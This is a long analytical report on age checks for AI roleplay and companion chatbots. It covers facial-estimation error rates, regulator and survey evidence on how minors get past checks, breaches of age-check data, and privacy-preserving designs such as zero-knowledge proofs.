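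A modest increase in average error can let through many more minors. Rijo gives 3.08 years as a mean error recorded by NIST, about eight months more than in the example. If those errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 3.9 years, and a 17-year-old would pass a challenge age of 25 about 2% of the time, five times the 0.4% in the example. About 10% of 30-year-olds would also need a second check, double the example's share.

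Sorting children into narrow age bands is harder still. In October 2024, an algorithm from the British company Yoti had the smallest mean error in the NIST test for children aged 13 to 16, at 1.88 years. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that the algorithm correctly classified only 57% of them and had a false positive rate of 8.3% for children aged 8 to 12. Newer software will have improved on this, but the result should worry any company that plans separate chatbots for 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds.

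NIST also tested software in a laboratory rather than in a working service. A company can buy an accurate algorithm but set the threshold at 18, with no margin for error, and its users will be on phones in dim rooms. Ofcom treats performance in real conditions as a separate requirement, which it calls robustness. It found that most services could show that they had taken some steps against obvious tricks, but fewer had systematically tested how their checks perform in use.

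### Australia's trial and the problem of 16

The Australian government paid for a broader test before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) concluded that age assurance "can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively", and found no substantial technological limitation to doing so. The trial included 48 providers and covered documents, inference and parental consent as well as faces, according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial*.

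Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the volume on estimation, was more cautious. It found that no single approach suits every use and that a service has to configure its system to the context. According to Identity Week, the trial also acknowledged that errors are inevitable on either side of 16 and that people the software wrongly rejects will need another way to prove their age.

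The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, re-analysed the trial's data and argued that the trial had not found one commercially viable estimation system that met real-world requirements. It objected in particular that the trial recommended a system that would treat over 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, cites an analysis of trial data that found false positive rates of between 25% and 73% among age groups below 16.

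Some of those figures are roughly what we would expect. With the illustrative 3-year spread and a threshold of 16, 37% of 15-year-olds and 25% of 14-year-olds would pass. The figure for 10-year-olds is much higher than expected, because only about 2% of them would pass on the same assumptions. To pass 40%, software with that spread would have to overestimate their ages by about five years on average. A challenge age would lower the number, but a company ought to find out why its software overestimates children's ages by so much.

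The organisers and their critics were partly answering different questions. A system can be technically ready to deploy, handle data soundly and perform as its vendor claims, yet still admit far too many children at a particular threshold. The conclusion that age assurance "can be done" therefore gives a roleplay company almost no help in choosing a product or a threshold. The company needs each product's false adult rate at each age, measured with the settings it intends to use.

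The British government has since faced the same threshold with its own under-16 ban. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published in October, sets out which checks are good enough. Of the seven methods listed in Ofcom's guidance for adults, only four qualify at 16: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation. Stanciuc explains that credit-card, phone-network and email checks don't qualify because they can show only that someone is 18 or over.

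Ofcom says age estimates from faces have a margin of error of a few years and suggests backing them up with another method. It does not accept age inference as a check at sign-up, but sees it as a way to find under-16s who have already signed up, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). A company that wanted different chatbots for under-16s, 16- and 17-year-olds, and adults would have to check for two age thresholds, 16 and 18, and would have fewer methods available at 16.

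### Skin tone and sex

Age-estimation software can have an acceptable average error and still be consistently wrong about one group. Suppose the illustrative software with a 3-year spread overestimates the ages of people in one group by two years. At a challenge age of 25, 2.3% of 17-year-olds in that group would pass and reach adult material, six times the rate without that bias. If the software underestimates another group by two years, 16% of 30-year-olds in that group would need a second check, using ID, instead of 5%.

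Algorithms added to the NIST test in May 2025 had smaller demographic gaps than earlier ones, according to Biometric Update. The Free Speech Union of Australia alleges that age estimation failed on First Nations people in the Australian trial. Such a failure would be a serious defect in a national system, although the group has an interest in making the trial look bad.

Companies that use these checks often know too little about how accurate they are. Sixteen of the 32 services that Ofcom questioned mentioned demographic testing, but only two reported accuracy broken down by attributes such as gender, skin tone or age band. Services that found differences between groups generally described them as modest, and a few planned to train their models further as a result. Several relied on their supplier's tests without seeing what data the supplier had used.

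A claim that bias is "modest" should include a number. A two-year bias can matter a lot at the threshold, as the calculation above shows, even though it might look unremarkable in a table of average errors. A roleplay company should also want results for combinations of groups, such as dark-skinned girls of 16, because a tool can do well on women overall and on dark-skinned people overall but badly on dark-skinned women.

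### What happens on real services

Error rates are much harder to measure on a live service because the company doesn't already know which of its users are minors. Across the services in Ofcom's sample, an average of 58% of people who completed a check passed as adults, but this pass rate doesn't measure accuracy because nobody knows how many of the people attempting the check were adults.

Ofcom tested age inference by requiring the four social media services that rely on it to disclose how many users were receiving child protections. It then compared those counts with its own estimates of how many children use each service. The counts did not consistently match Ofcom's estimates, and in some cases they were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users.

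The comparison is imperfect because Ofcom's estimates include people who browse without logging in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. Two of the four services said they restrict sensitive content for anyone who is logged out, so children missing from their counts because they were logged out may have been protected anyway. Ofcom did not publish the size of the gaps or the names of the services. The comparison is still enough reason to distrust a company's assurance that its model works, but not enough to calculate a false adult rate. Ofcom now wants these services to replace inference or add another method, unless they can produce reliable evidence that inference is highly effective.

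A more basic problem was that some services used face scans without a challenge age. Five of the social media services let people browse freely and checked age only when someone tried to open adult content. All five offered face scans, and four set no challenge age. Their actual error rates are unknown, but in the illustrative table, more than a third of 17-year-olds pass when there is no challenge age (left-hand column). Just under two-thirds of all the services in the sample that used face scans had set a challenge age, most commonly 21, well below the 25 that NIST uses in its test.

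Dating apps offer the closest thing to a before-and-after test because they are meant to exclude minors altogether. In May 2025, before the UK's new child-safety duties took effect, 12% of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps. In December, with age checks in place, the figure was still 12%. Average time per visitor in December ranged from one to four hours depending on the app, which suggests that visitors were getting past the age checks.

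These figures come from small samples of 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December. If they were simple random samples, the margin of error on the change would be about seven percentage points either way, so a fall from 12% to 6% could easily have gone unnoticed. A near-disappearance of minors would have been visible, but it did not happen.

The dating services' settings offer a plausible explanation. Several were using face scans without a challenge age, and two of the four had no liveness detection. They have begun to fix both problems since Ofcom contacted them, so the December figure reflects the performance of badly configured checks, not the best that the technology can do. The services later identified fewer than 0.04% of the users who had completed a check as under 18. Given the 12% figure, this seems more likely to mean that the apps rarely noticed the minors they had let in than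 that they had let in very few.

### ChatGPT's 12%

In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI's age prediction system had been classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. This is the most relevant figure for chatbots. The Decoder, relaying the report, put the number of under-age ChatGPT users at about 100 million a week. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, also relayed the 12% figure and described concern inside the company that minors could reach erotica.

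If the rate applied evenly to those users, 12 million minors would get the adult version in a given week. Halving the error rate would still leave six million. A system that looks accurate enough in a pilot study can therefore misclassify millions of children at this scale. The rate describes the system in early 2026, before OpenAI launched its separate version for teenagers, and may have changed since.

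The 12% is also an average, and a 17-year-old who writes like a university student is presumably much more likely to be misclassified than a 13-year-old. As with facial age estimation, the model will tend to misclassify the same people repeatedly, so each minor doesn't face a new 12% chance every week. OpenAI's predictions can change, though, as it collects more information about an account.

OpenAI could reduce the false adult rate by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as an adult, but more adults would then end up in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults already stuck there, some of whom considered age verification an invasion of privacy. For every 100 million adult users, each additional percentage point in the false minor rate inconveniences another million people. For erotica, wrongly restricting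 adults still seems better than wrongly admitting minors.

The number of minors who would reach an adult mode depends on whether the age prediction alone unlocks it. Altman spoke of erotica for "verified adults", which suggests a further check. If all 12 million misclassified minors tried to get in, and an ID or face check wrongly passed 2% of them, 240,000 would get in. That is a lot of children, but it is a fiftieth of the number who would get in on the prediction alone. Age inference is much more defensible as a way to choose a cautious default than as the only check on access to explicit roleplay.

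A dedicated roleplay company would probably find it harder than OpenAI does to infer users' ages. People ask ChatGPT about algebra homework, mortgages and back pain, which all give some indication of age. On a roleplay app, a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old may both spend the evening playing a vampire, and the company has to estimate their ages from their spelling, their vocabulary and the times they use the app.

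## How do minors get past age checks?

An age check with a very low false adult rate can still admit a 15-year-old if his adult brother takes it for him, because the software correctly classifies the brother's face as an adult's. Circumvention therefore has to be studied separately from accuracy. Most of the evidence on it comes from the UK, where pornography sites and some social media services have had to use strong checks since July 2025, and from Australia, where the ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025.

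### The routes and the safeguards

The simplest method is to type a false date of birth. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (BMG Research, 2026), a survey of 2,299 UK children aged 11 to 17 for the British government, found that this was the most common way of pretending to be older. It works only where sites rely on users to state their own age. Stronger checks take more effort to get past, and companies can block some methods much more easily than others.

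**False location.** Services often run age checks only in countries whose laws require them. A child in Leeds can use a VPN to appear to be in a country with no such law, and the service then never shows the check. Better accuracy, liveness detection and limits on retries therefore don't help. A company could prevent this by checking users in every country, but that would inconvenience many adults whose governments don't require it.

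**Borrowed and shared accounts.** Many services check a user's age once and attach the result to the account, so anyone with the password, including a child, can get in. Most of the services that Ofcom questioned do not routinely repeat the check. Repeating it would catch some of these children, especially if a login from a new device or a change in behaviour triggers it. Device binding, which ties the result to the phone or computer on which the adult passed, stops a child from using the account on their own phone but not on a tablet that the whole family uses.

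**A parent or adult sibling can take the check for a minor** and then hand back the device. The usual safeguards don't catch this during the check, because a real adult is in front of the camera and matches their own ID. Repeat checks help only if the adult gets tired of taking them or isn't at home. Age inference might later detect that the account's user writes like a child.

Some parents help their children pass age checks, but estimates of how many vary. Particle's *UK Kids Are Evading Online Age Checks With Simple Tricks, Report Finds* describes an Internet Matters survey in which 17% of parents of 9- to 16-year-olds had helped their child pass a check and another 9% had knowingly let it happen. In the BMG Research survey, only 4% of children said a parent had actively helped. Some of the parents were presumably helping a 12-year-old get into a game, which is little evidence of whether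 they would do the same for an erotic chatbot.

**False documents.** Of the children who told BMG Research they had got past a check by pretending to be someone older, 11% had used a parent's or relative's ID and 5% someone else's, or about 3% and 1% of all children. Matching the ID to a live face should stop most of them, but is less reliable when the ID belongs to a sibling who looks similar. Detecting forgeries requires a separate authenticity check. For credit cards, the bank similarly asks the user to confirm that they control the account. A child who has copied his mother's card number will fail this check unless he also has her phone.

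**Deceiving a face check.** Children have held up pictures of adults, submitted video game characters and drawn on moustaches. Liveness detection deals with pictures and recordings, and 25 of the 29 services in Ofcom's sample that used face scans said they had it. It doesn't catch a drawn-on moustache, because the face is live. The best defence against disguises is a high challenge age, such as 25, which a 16-year-old can't reach with a disguise that adds two years. About 1% of all children in the BMG Research survey had used a disguise or an altered image. The Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, told Ofcom that attacks using fakes typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. The association has an interest in saying so, but some services do have weak safeguards, including the dating apps that ran face scans without liveness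 detection.

### How many UK children say they do it

The survey figures range from 5% to 39%, largely because researchers asked different questions.

| Survey | Ages | What children reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2025 to February 2026 | 13–17 | Knowing how to get around strong checks | 16% |
| Same survey | 13–17 | Having done so in the past 12 months | 5% |
| Ofcom, March 2026 | 11–17 | Using a VPN in the past six months | 25% |
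| Same survey | 11–17 | Using one in that time to reach content for older people or age-restricted features | 5% |
| BMG Research, May 2026 | 11–17 | Ever getting around any age check | 39% |
| Same survey | 11–17 | Ever getting past a check by changing their apparent location | 10% |

Ofcom's question about strong checks gave credit card details, photo ID and face scans as examples. BMG Research's 39% also includes children who had ever got past a check by ticking a box or making up a birthday. The Internet Matters survey, which found that 32% had got past a check in the previous two months, counted fake birthdays too. Ofcom's 5% is therefore much more relevant to a company that plans to use face scans or ID.

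The 5% estimate may still be too low. Of the children who had got around a check, 60% told BMG Research that they had encountered a strong one. That is 23% of all children. Many of them will have encountered a face scan on one site and lied about their birthday on another, so 23% is a generous upper limit on the share who have beaten a strong check. The true figure is probably much closer to 5%, but these surveys don't show how close.

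The 5% is also a share of all teenagers, including those who have never faced a strong check. Only 45% of children in the BMG Research survey had faced one. Combining the two surveys suggests that about one in nine of those who had faced a strong check got around one in the past year, though this estimate is rough because the surveys cover different age groups. Many of the rest had no particular wish to get around one, so the success rate must be higher among teenagers who badly want to get in. That rate is the figure a roleplay company most needs, but none of these surveys measured it.

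VPN surveys have a similar problem. Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025) found that 21% of UK children aged 8 to 17 had ever used one, while Internet Matters found that 8% of those aged 9 to 17 had done so in the past year, with no significant change over two years. Most of this use is unrelated to age checks. When BMG Research asked children who had used a VPN for their reasons, the most common answer was to keep their activity private, and only 22% said they used it to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. Of current users, 43% had a parent who paid for the VPN.

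VPN use is much higher among teenagers with a motive to avoid age checks. In February 2026 Ofcom surveyed people who had accessed pornography online, and 77% of the 16- and 17-year-olds said they had ever used a VPN. Among those who planned to access pornography again, the figure was 87%. The sample is not representative, and the question did not ask whether they had used the VPN to avoid an age check. But these teenagers clearly have access to VPNs, and an average across all children understates their use.

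Ofcom's estimate of daily VPN users in the UK rose from 1.2 million before the checks began in July 2025 to 2.2 million afterwards. The data comes from phone apps and doesn't show users' ages. The UK has under 6 million people aged 11 to 17, so the 5% who used a VPN to reach age-restricted material number fewer than 300,000. Even if all of them had started after July 2025 and used a VPN every day, they would account for less than a third of the increase. Teenagers avoiding age checks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, unless they greatly underreport their VPN use to researchers.

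The size of the rise in VPN use is uncertain. Ofcom's earlier figures showed daily users doubling to about 1.5 million, then falling to 900,000 by November. TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act* says those figures came from the analytics company Apptopia. The newer data, from a different supplier, shows no such fall.

### Why children may under-report

Children who say in a survey that they got past an age check are admitting to breaking a rule, often with a parent nearby. BMG Research gave its survey to parents first, and most then passed the device to their child. Ofcom warns that its figures may be too low because children are reluctant to admit rule-breaking to a researcher.

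There is a hint of this in BMG Research's data. In response to a question late in the survey, which came with a reminder that individual answers would stay private, 4% of children said they had used settings or tools to change their apparent location and get past a check, although they had not admitted earlier to ever using a VPN. Some may have changed a region setting on their phone, which isn't a VPN. Others had probably decided it was now safe to tell the truth.

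A list experiment can reduce the embarrassment. The Gambling Commission's *What do young people really know about Virtual Private Networks (VPNs)?* (2026) reports one with 1,020 children aged 11 to 17. Half saw a list of four mildly naughty things people do online, and half saw the same list plus using a VPN to reach gambling sites. Each child said only how many items applied, so nobody had to admit to a particular one. The first group averaged 2.10 items and the second 2.23, and the difference of 0.13 implies that the extra item applied to about 13% of children.

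The children counted things they thought their friends or other people their age had done, so the 13% is an estimate of what they believe about their peers, and teenagers may well overestimate how often their peers break rules. The estimate is also imprecise. If individual answers typically varied by about one item, the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points either way. The method is promising, and it would be worth repeating with a much larger sample, asking children about their own behaviour at a strong age check.

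### Why the Australian figures look so much worse

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, surveyed Australian teenagers four months after the ban on under-16s took effect. About 25% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with it. Two months later, about 5% were.

Most of the 95% of young teenagers who ignore an age limit in Australia may never have faced an age check, so that figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 5% who report getting around strong checks in Britain. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator's first compliance report, includes a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. Among parents whose child had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban, about seven in ten said the child still had an account there. The most common reason, selected by 67% of parents whose child had kept any account,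 was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

Platforms that did run checks sometimes ran them badly. Some let under-16s repeat the same method until they passed. Some encouraged children who had already declared an age under 16 to attempt a check. The Australian Government complained that platforms closed children's accounts but did too little to stop the children from immediately opening new ones. Platforms could fix all of these problems without better technology.

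Children's own answers show that the ban had a small effect. In the regulator's longer study, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% three months into it, according to eSafety (2026). Use of the platforms with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Some of that use is lawful, because the ban covers holding an account but not watching videos while logged out. A smaller study in New South Wales found that over 85% of under-16s were still using the platforms at three months, most of them through their own accounts, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*.

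Social media also gives teenagers an unusually strong reason to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues found that teenagers wanted two out of three of their peers to comply with the ban before they would, and that they saw those who complied as less popular. A 14-year-old who leaves Snapchat while her friends stay misses their plans for Saturday. Becker Friedman Institute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a summary of the same research, contrasts this with smoking among young adults, where well-connected people tended to quit together. The law also sets no penalty for children or parents, as CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership* points out, so teenagers risk very little by ignoring it.

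Australia therefore shows what happens when companies half-heartedly apply an age limit to something teenagers already use with all their friends. It is much weaker evidence about how many teenagers can get past a well-run check. Better evidence may come, because the eSafety Commissioner said in August 2026 that enforcement action against the platforms was likely (MLex, 2026). If more children have to face a check, researchers will be able to see how many get past it.

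### Would a roleplay chatbot attract more attempts?

None of these surveys gives separate figures for chatbots, so comparing them with video sites or social media is a matter of inference.

Minors may try to get past age checks less often on roleplay products than on social media. A chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends are on it, so the peer pressure that Bursztyn and colleagues describe should be weaker. Borrowing a parent's account is also less appealing, because the parent could read the whole conversation, whereas a video site's history shows only the titles watched. Few teenagers would want to ask a parent to pass a face scan for them so that they can roleplay a romance with a chatbot.

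A companion that remembers a year of conversations is harder to replace than a pornographic video, so a teenager who loses access to it has a reason to keep trying every way back in. Getting through is also more rewarding, because one successful check on an account can give months of daily use. A roleplay chatbot might therefore see fewer teenagers try to get past its checks than a social network would, but those who try might be more persistent. They would probably include the most dependent users, whom the company has most reason to keep out.

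An AI roleplay company has one advantage over a video site that people visit without logging in, because it sees the same account day after day. It can ask for another age check when the account appears on a new phone or the user says something that suggests they are a minor, such as mentioning a chemistry teacher. Children who had got around checks told BMG Research that harder checks (44%), the risk of a permanent ban (40%) and a message to their parents (39%) would make them less likely to do it again, while 12% said nothing on the list would. A permanent ban would presumably deter someone attached to a particular character more than someone looking for a video.

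## What do age checks cost in privacy and access?

Repeat checks and ID matching make it harder for a teenager to get past an age gate, but they also require adults to hand over more personal data, more often. The volume of checks is already large, with the 32 UK services in Ofcom's sample completing over 69 million in the second half of 2025.

### Where the data goes

Many websites hire a specialist company to run their age checks. In *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to the data at one of these companies, Yoti. In the US states they studied that require age checks, they found Yoti on over 60% of the sites that had them. They examined the code that runs in the user's browser, recorded what it sent and to whom, and read Yoti's privacy policies.

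| Method | What the user provides | Outside organisations that may learn something |
|---|---|---|
| Face estimate | A live photo, plus details of the device and browser | Companies that look up internet addresses |
| Photo ID | Photos of the document and, if the website wants a match, of the face | The association of US licensing authorities, a data broker, identity-checking firms |
| Credit card | Card number, expiry date, security code and postcode | The payment company Stripe, the card network, the user's bank |
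| Phone number | Name, date of birth, address and number | Telecoms firms such as Telesign and Twilio |
| Email | Email address | The data company Versium |

These organisations learn very different amounts. A company that looks up internet addresses learns only that somebody at a particular address started an age check. The bank sees a 40-cent authorisation from "YOTI LTD". Stripe received the card details and, when the researchers tested it, the name of the website that had sent the user to Yoti, so it could have linked a cardholder to a visit to an adult site. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that Yoti has since told them it fixed this, but they have not confirmed the fix.

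Yoti disputes the study and has asked for a retraction, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti presses universities for evidence, weighs legal action over age assurance paper*. Its chief executive called the allegation that the company shares facial images with third parties "wholly false" and invited an independent audit, Biometric Update reported. Yoti may be right about facial images. A Georgia Tech blog post suggested that card companies might receive them, but the paper lists only one flow of face photos, to Yoti's Indian arm when a website has ordered a manual review of an ID check. The paper's findings about card details and internet addresses don't depend on the claim about facial images.

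### How long companies keep it

One pornography service told Ofcom that its face-scan supplier keeps facial images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service said it generally stores data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days, and another had cut its limit for photographs from seven days to three. According to Minocha and colleagues, Yoti's policy is to delete data from most checks immediately. But the company keeps photos from abandoned ID checks for 25 hours, may process an ID for up to 28 days if a person has to review it, and stores a record of each result for up to six months.

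These differences in retention time greatly affect how many people's images a break-in exposes. A service that checks 10,000 people a day and deletes their images after an hour holds images of about 400 people at any moment. If it keeps them for 30 days, it holds images of 300,000. Short retention helps much less against an intruder who stays for months and copies each image as it arrives.

Users also can't check how long age-check providers keep their data. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on European adult sites, reports that most providers have no audited guarantees about how much data they collect, how long they keep it or whether they link it to other data. Tom's Guide's *Can you trust age verification agencies with your data?* found that one provider, Au10tix, doesn't say in its privacy policy how long it keeps user data. Legislators sometimes make the problem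 worse by requiring long retention. Tennessee's law on adult websites mandates at least seven years of "anonymized" age-check records.

### Why intimate conversations raise the stakes

A thief who steals a user's driving licence along with their roleplay log has ideal material for blackmail, because the two together show what a named person said in private to a character they thought of as a lover. A log under a made-up username is mostly useless by itself, unless the user mentioned their real name or employer, though the licence alone can still be used for fraud.

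In September 2024, hackers took data from Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" site. According to Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their details appear in a breach, the data included 1.9 million email addresses and prompts that users had written to generate images. Many of the prompts were sexual, and many described the sexual exploitation of children. Some users had presumably signed up with throwaway addresses, but these would not have hidden their identities if the site had also stored their passports.

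A company can avoid most of this danger by recording only that an account belongs to an adult, and not the name or document number used to check. An age check takes more privacy from someone using the free version under a pseudonym than from a subscriber, whom the company's payment records may already identify.

Age inference doesn't require users to submit documents, at least at first. Social media services told Ofcom that they preferred it because ID checks would mean collecting official documents from huge numbers of young users, whereas inference relies largely on information the services already have. On a roleplay service, most of that information is in users' conversations, so a company that wants a decent age estimate will probably have to analyse what people write to their companions.

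Estimating users' ages from their chats needn't expose the chats to anyone new, because the chatbot already processes every message to reply. But it uses the chats for a second purpose, which users may not expect when they confide in a character. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors still have to provide a face scan or ID.

### The Discord breach

The best-known breach of age-check data involved users of Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, who had appealed against a decision about their age. Users could send in a photo of their ID with an appeal. Discord's customer support contractor, 5CA, reviewed these photos.

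An intruder got into Discord's customer service platform between 20 and 22 September 2025 through a compromised device at the contractor, according to Discord's *Notice of Data Incident*, a letter to affected users. Discord shut out the intruder, who wanted a ransom, on 22 September. Three days later it discovered that users' data was affected, and it began emailing people around 3 October.

Discord at first described the stolen documents as "a small number of government-ID images". Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) put the number of users whose ID photos may have been exposed at approximately 70,000. Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025) reported that outside observers suspected there were more. According to PC Gamer, Discord replied that the larger figures were wrong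 and part of the extortion attempt. Both sides have an obvious interest in the figure, since a higher number would help the extortionists and hurt Discord.

The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards, and messages to support staff. Discord said the breach did not involve passwords, full card numbers or users' other conversations on the platform. It offered affected users 12 months of credit monitoring and said it had no evidence of misuse.

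The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that the contractor's system was never designed for sensitive data, and that collecting less would have reduced the damage. That seems right, but the age-check industry still bears some responsibility, because any check that makes mistakes needs a way to correct them. If users have to email their passports to customer support, the company will accumulate copies of passports. This would be especially unwise for a roleplay company, because its support tickets may also contain complaints about what a companion said. It could instead send people who appeal back to a specialist checker and keep only the new result.

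### A much larger breach in 2026

In September 2026 KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal marketplace was selling scans of more than 153 million North American driving licences. Brian Krebs, the journalist who runs the site, found his own licence there. He also searched for friends and relatives, with their permission, and the nine whose licences he found confirmed they had been travelling on or very close to the dates stamped on the images. Krebs traced the scans through car rental desks and a cannabis shop to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for businesses.

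IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September but did not say how many people were affected. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the company had told search engines not to index the notice. The hackers selling the licence scans claimed to have been copying new data for over a year, and their stock grew by nearly 400,000 licences in a single day.

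Critics of online age checks took the breach as proof that they had been right, as in Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026). But people had shown most of these licences at a counter, so the case is weak evidence of how well online age-check companies protect data. It does show how much harm a breach can do when one supplier stores scans for thousands of businesses. A security researcher told Krebs that the leak is particularly dangerous for people fleeing domestic violence, because they can't change their faces when they move.

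Companies that check IDs online have had security failures too. Au10tix, which has checked IDs for TikTok, Uber and X, left administrator passwords exposed for more than a year, according to 404 Media. Hackers could have used them to get images of users' faces and driving licences.

### Adults who refuse

In Ofcom's February 2026 survey of people who had accessed pornography online, 96% of active users who had chosen not to prove their age cited concerns about personal data, as did 96% of those who had ways of bypassing the checks. Among people who had stopped visiting pornography sites and did not plan to return because of concerns about proving their age, 76% did not want to share personal information with such sites, 75% worried that nobody would protect it, and 71% did not trust the companies that run the checks.

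The 96% is a share of the people who refused, so it doesn't show how many adults refuse. Some may also have ticked a privacy reason when they just didn't want to make the effort. But the privacy concern is consistent with how pornography users behave, since 52% of active users always view it in a private browsing window, which keeps it out of the browser's history. Private browsing doesn't offer users of a companion chatbot the same protection, because a companion that remembers them needs an account and a stored history.

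People can favour age checks and still refuse to take one. Nearly all of the 20 adults whom Ofcom interviewed for a long-running study supported stricter checks in principle, but one said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". An obscure roleplay app would fit that description. A dating industry body told Ofcom that smaller platforms lose more users at the check because people trust them less, so a small company may lose more of its adult users than ChatGPT would with the same check.

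### Adults who can't pass

*Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, concluded that no single method works for everyone. For example, many adults don't have ID, which is a problem if a face scan sends them to a second check that requires it.

This affects young adults most. In the illustrative face scan described earlier, a challenge age of 25 sends about 98% of 19-year-olds but only 5% of 30-year-olds to a second check. Suppose 5% of adults of every age have no document or record that the service accepts. The gate would then exclude 4.9% of 19-year-olds and about 0.25% of 30-year-olds. An exclusion rate that is small across all adults could therefore be substantial among a roleplay service's customers, many of whom are probably young.

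An appeals process should help adults whom the software misclassifies as minors, but Ofcom found that many services had not fully implemented one. An AI companion company should at least preserve the account until it decides the appeal, so that an adult blocked by mistake doesn't lose their conversations.

Age checks can also keep adults from material that has little to do with sex. Coda Story reported that UK users had run into age gates on forums about war crimes, sexual assault and quitting smoking. Websites where sex workers advertise anonymously now require ID, which may push some sex workers into riskier work offline. If a roleplay company put every dark theme behind its age gate, an adult without ID couldn't use the product to rehearse a conversation with an abusive relative.

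### Designs that reveal less

A company can check age without collecting a pile of passports. The available designs differ in what they hide and from whom.

With on-device estimation, software on the user's phone examines the face and sends the service only the result, the time and the method. Neither the service nor an outside checker receives the photo. Two social media services told Ofcom that they already do this. However, a user who controls the device may be able to tamper with the process. Minocha and colleagues demonstrated a related weakness in Yoti's browser-based check, which does send the photo to a server. They wrote a browser extension that swapped in a different photo before the upload, and the check still passed.

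In the more common design, the service sends the user to a third-party checker, which examines a face or document and tells the service only whether the user passed. Several pornography services described this arrangement to Ofcom. It hides the user's identity from the service but not from the checker, which also knows which service the user wants to enter. Rescorla and colleagues note that no technical barrier stops the two companies from combining their records, and users can't tell whether they have.

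Reusable age checks let people prove their age once and receive digital tokens that other services accept, so fewer companies handle their identity documents. But if a token has a fixed serial number, services can compare records and recognise the same person. If each service has to ask the issuer whether a token is valid, the issuer learns which services the person uses. Single-use tokens that a service can check by itself avoid both problems. Ofcom lists reusable checks among the developments that could lower companies' costs.

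Zero-knowledge proofs hide the most. They are a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For age, they work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a licensing authority, establishes who the user is and puts a credential containing their date of birth on their phone. The credential carries a digital signature, a code that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check.
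2. A website asks for proof that the user is over 18 and sends a random number.
3. The phone calculates a proof that it holds a credential with a genuine signature and that the date of birth in it is at least 18 years ago. The calculation includes the random number, so nobody can record the proof and reuse it later.
4. The website checks the proof against the issuer's published key, without contacting the issuer.

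The website never sees the name, the date of birth or the signature, so it can't use the proof to match the user with a visitor to another site. The issuer doesn't find out where the user presented the credential. The website can still see the user's internet address and whatever they type, so even a perfect proof won't anonymise a roleplay log that mentions their workplace.

Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that these systems still need an identity check at the start, which creates a target for hackers. This is true, but the size of the problem depends on who issues the credential. A licensing authority already holds people's photos and dates of birth, so it can issue credentials without creating a new collection of data, while a private company that scans passports to issue them does create one.

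Georgia Tech's researchers think such systems are probably better for privacy than what websites use now, but say their deployment is still at an early stage. They also warn that a government that can cancel someone's credential could shut that person out of much of the internet.

### The EU's age verification app

The largest attempt to put this into practice is an app from the European Commission, which announced on 15 April that it was ready for deployment (*European age verification app to keep children safe online*, 2026). Users set it up with a government ID or a similar credential, and the app uses zero-knowledge proofs to show platforms that they are old enough. Countries have to adapt it before their citizens can use it, and France, Germany, Spain, Denmark and Ireland plan to build it into their national digital identity wallets, according to the law firm Matheson.

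heise online's *EU age verification app* reported that, within hours of the EU presenting its age verification app, the security consultant Paul Moore showed he could break into it in under two minutes. He found that the app stored biometric data and photos unencrypted on the phone. The Commission said it had fixed this in a version released on 17 April, according to TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, but some security experts thought the whole approach was at fault. Zago's (2026) *EU Age Verification App*, an independent analysis of a pilot version, argued that the app's face matching and liveness detection ran without protection from the phone's secure hardware.

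Moore's discovery was embarrassing, but a thief would need access to a person's phone to exploit the unencrypted files on it, whereas the intruder at Discord's contractor potentially reached 70,000 people's documents at once. The weakness that Zago describes would do more to help a teenager fool the app than to help a stranger find out who uses it. Neither flaw is in the zero-knowledge method itself. On 29 April the European Commission (2026) urged countries to adopt age verification quickly, with independent security testing, and promised a list of approved providers.

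### Should services check everyone?

EFF (2026), a US digital rights group, argues that every method of age assurance collects sensitive information and that laws requiring it create systems of censorship and surveillance. On this view, better engineering would not resolve the objection, because adults should not have to prove anything to read or write lawful material, and the infrastructure for checking them will spread to other uses.

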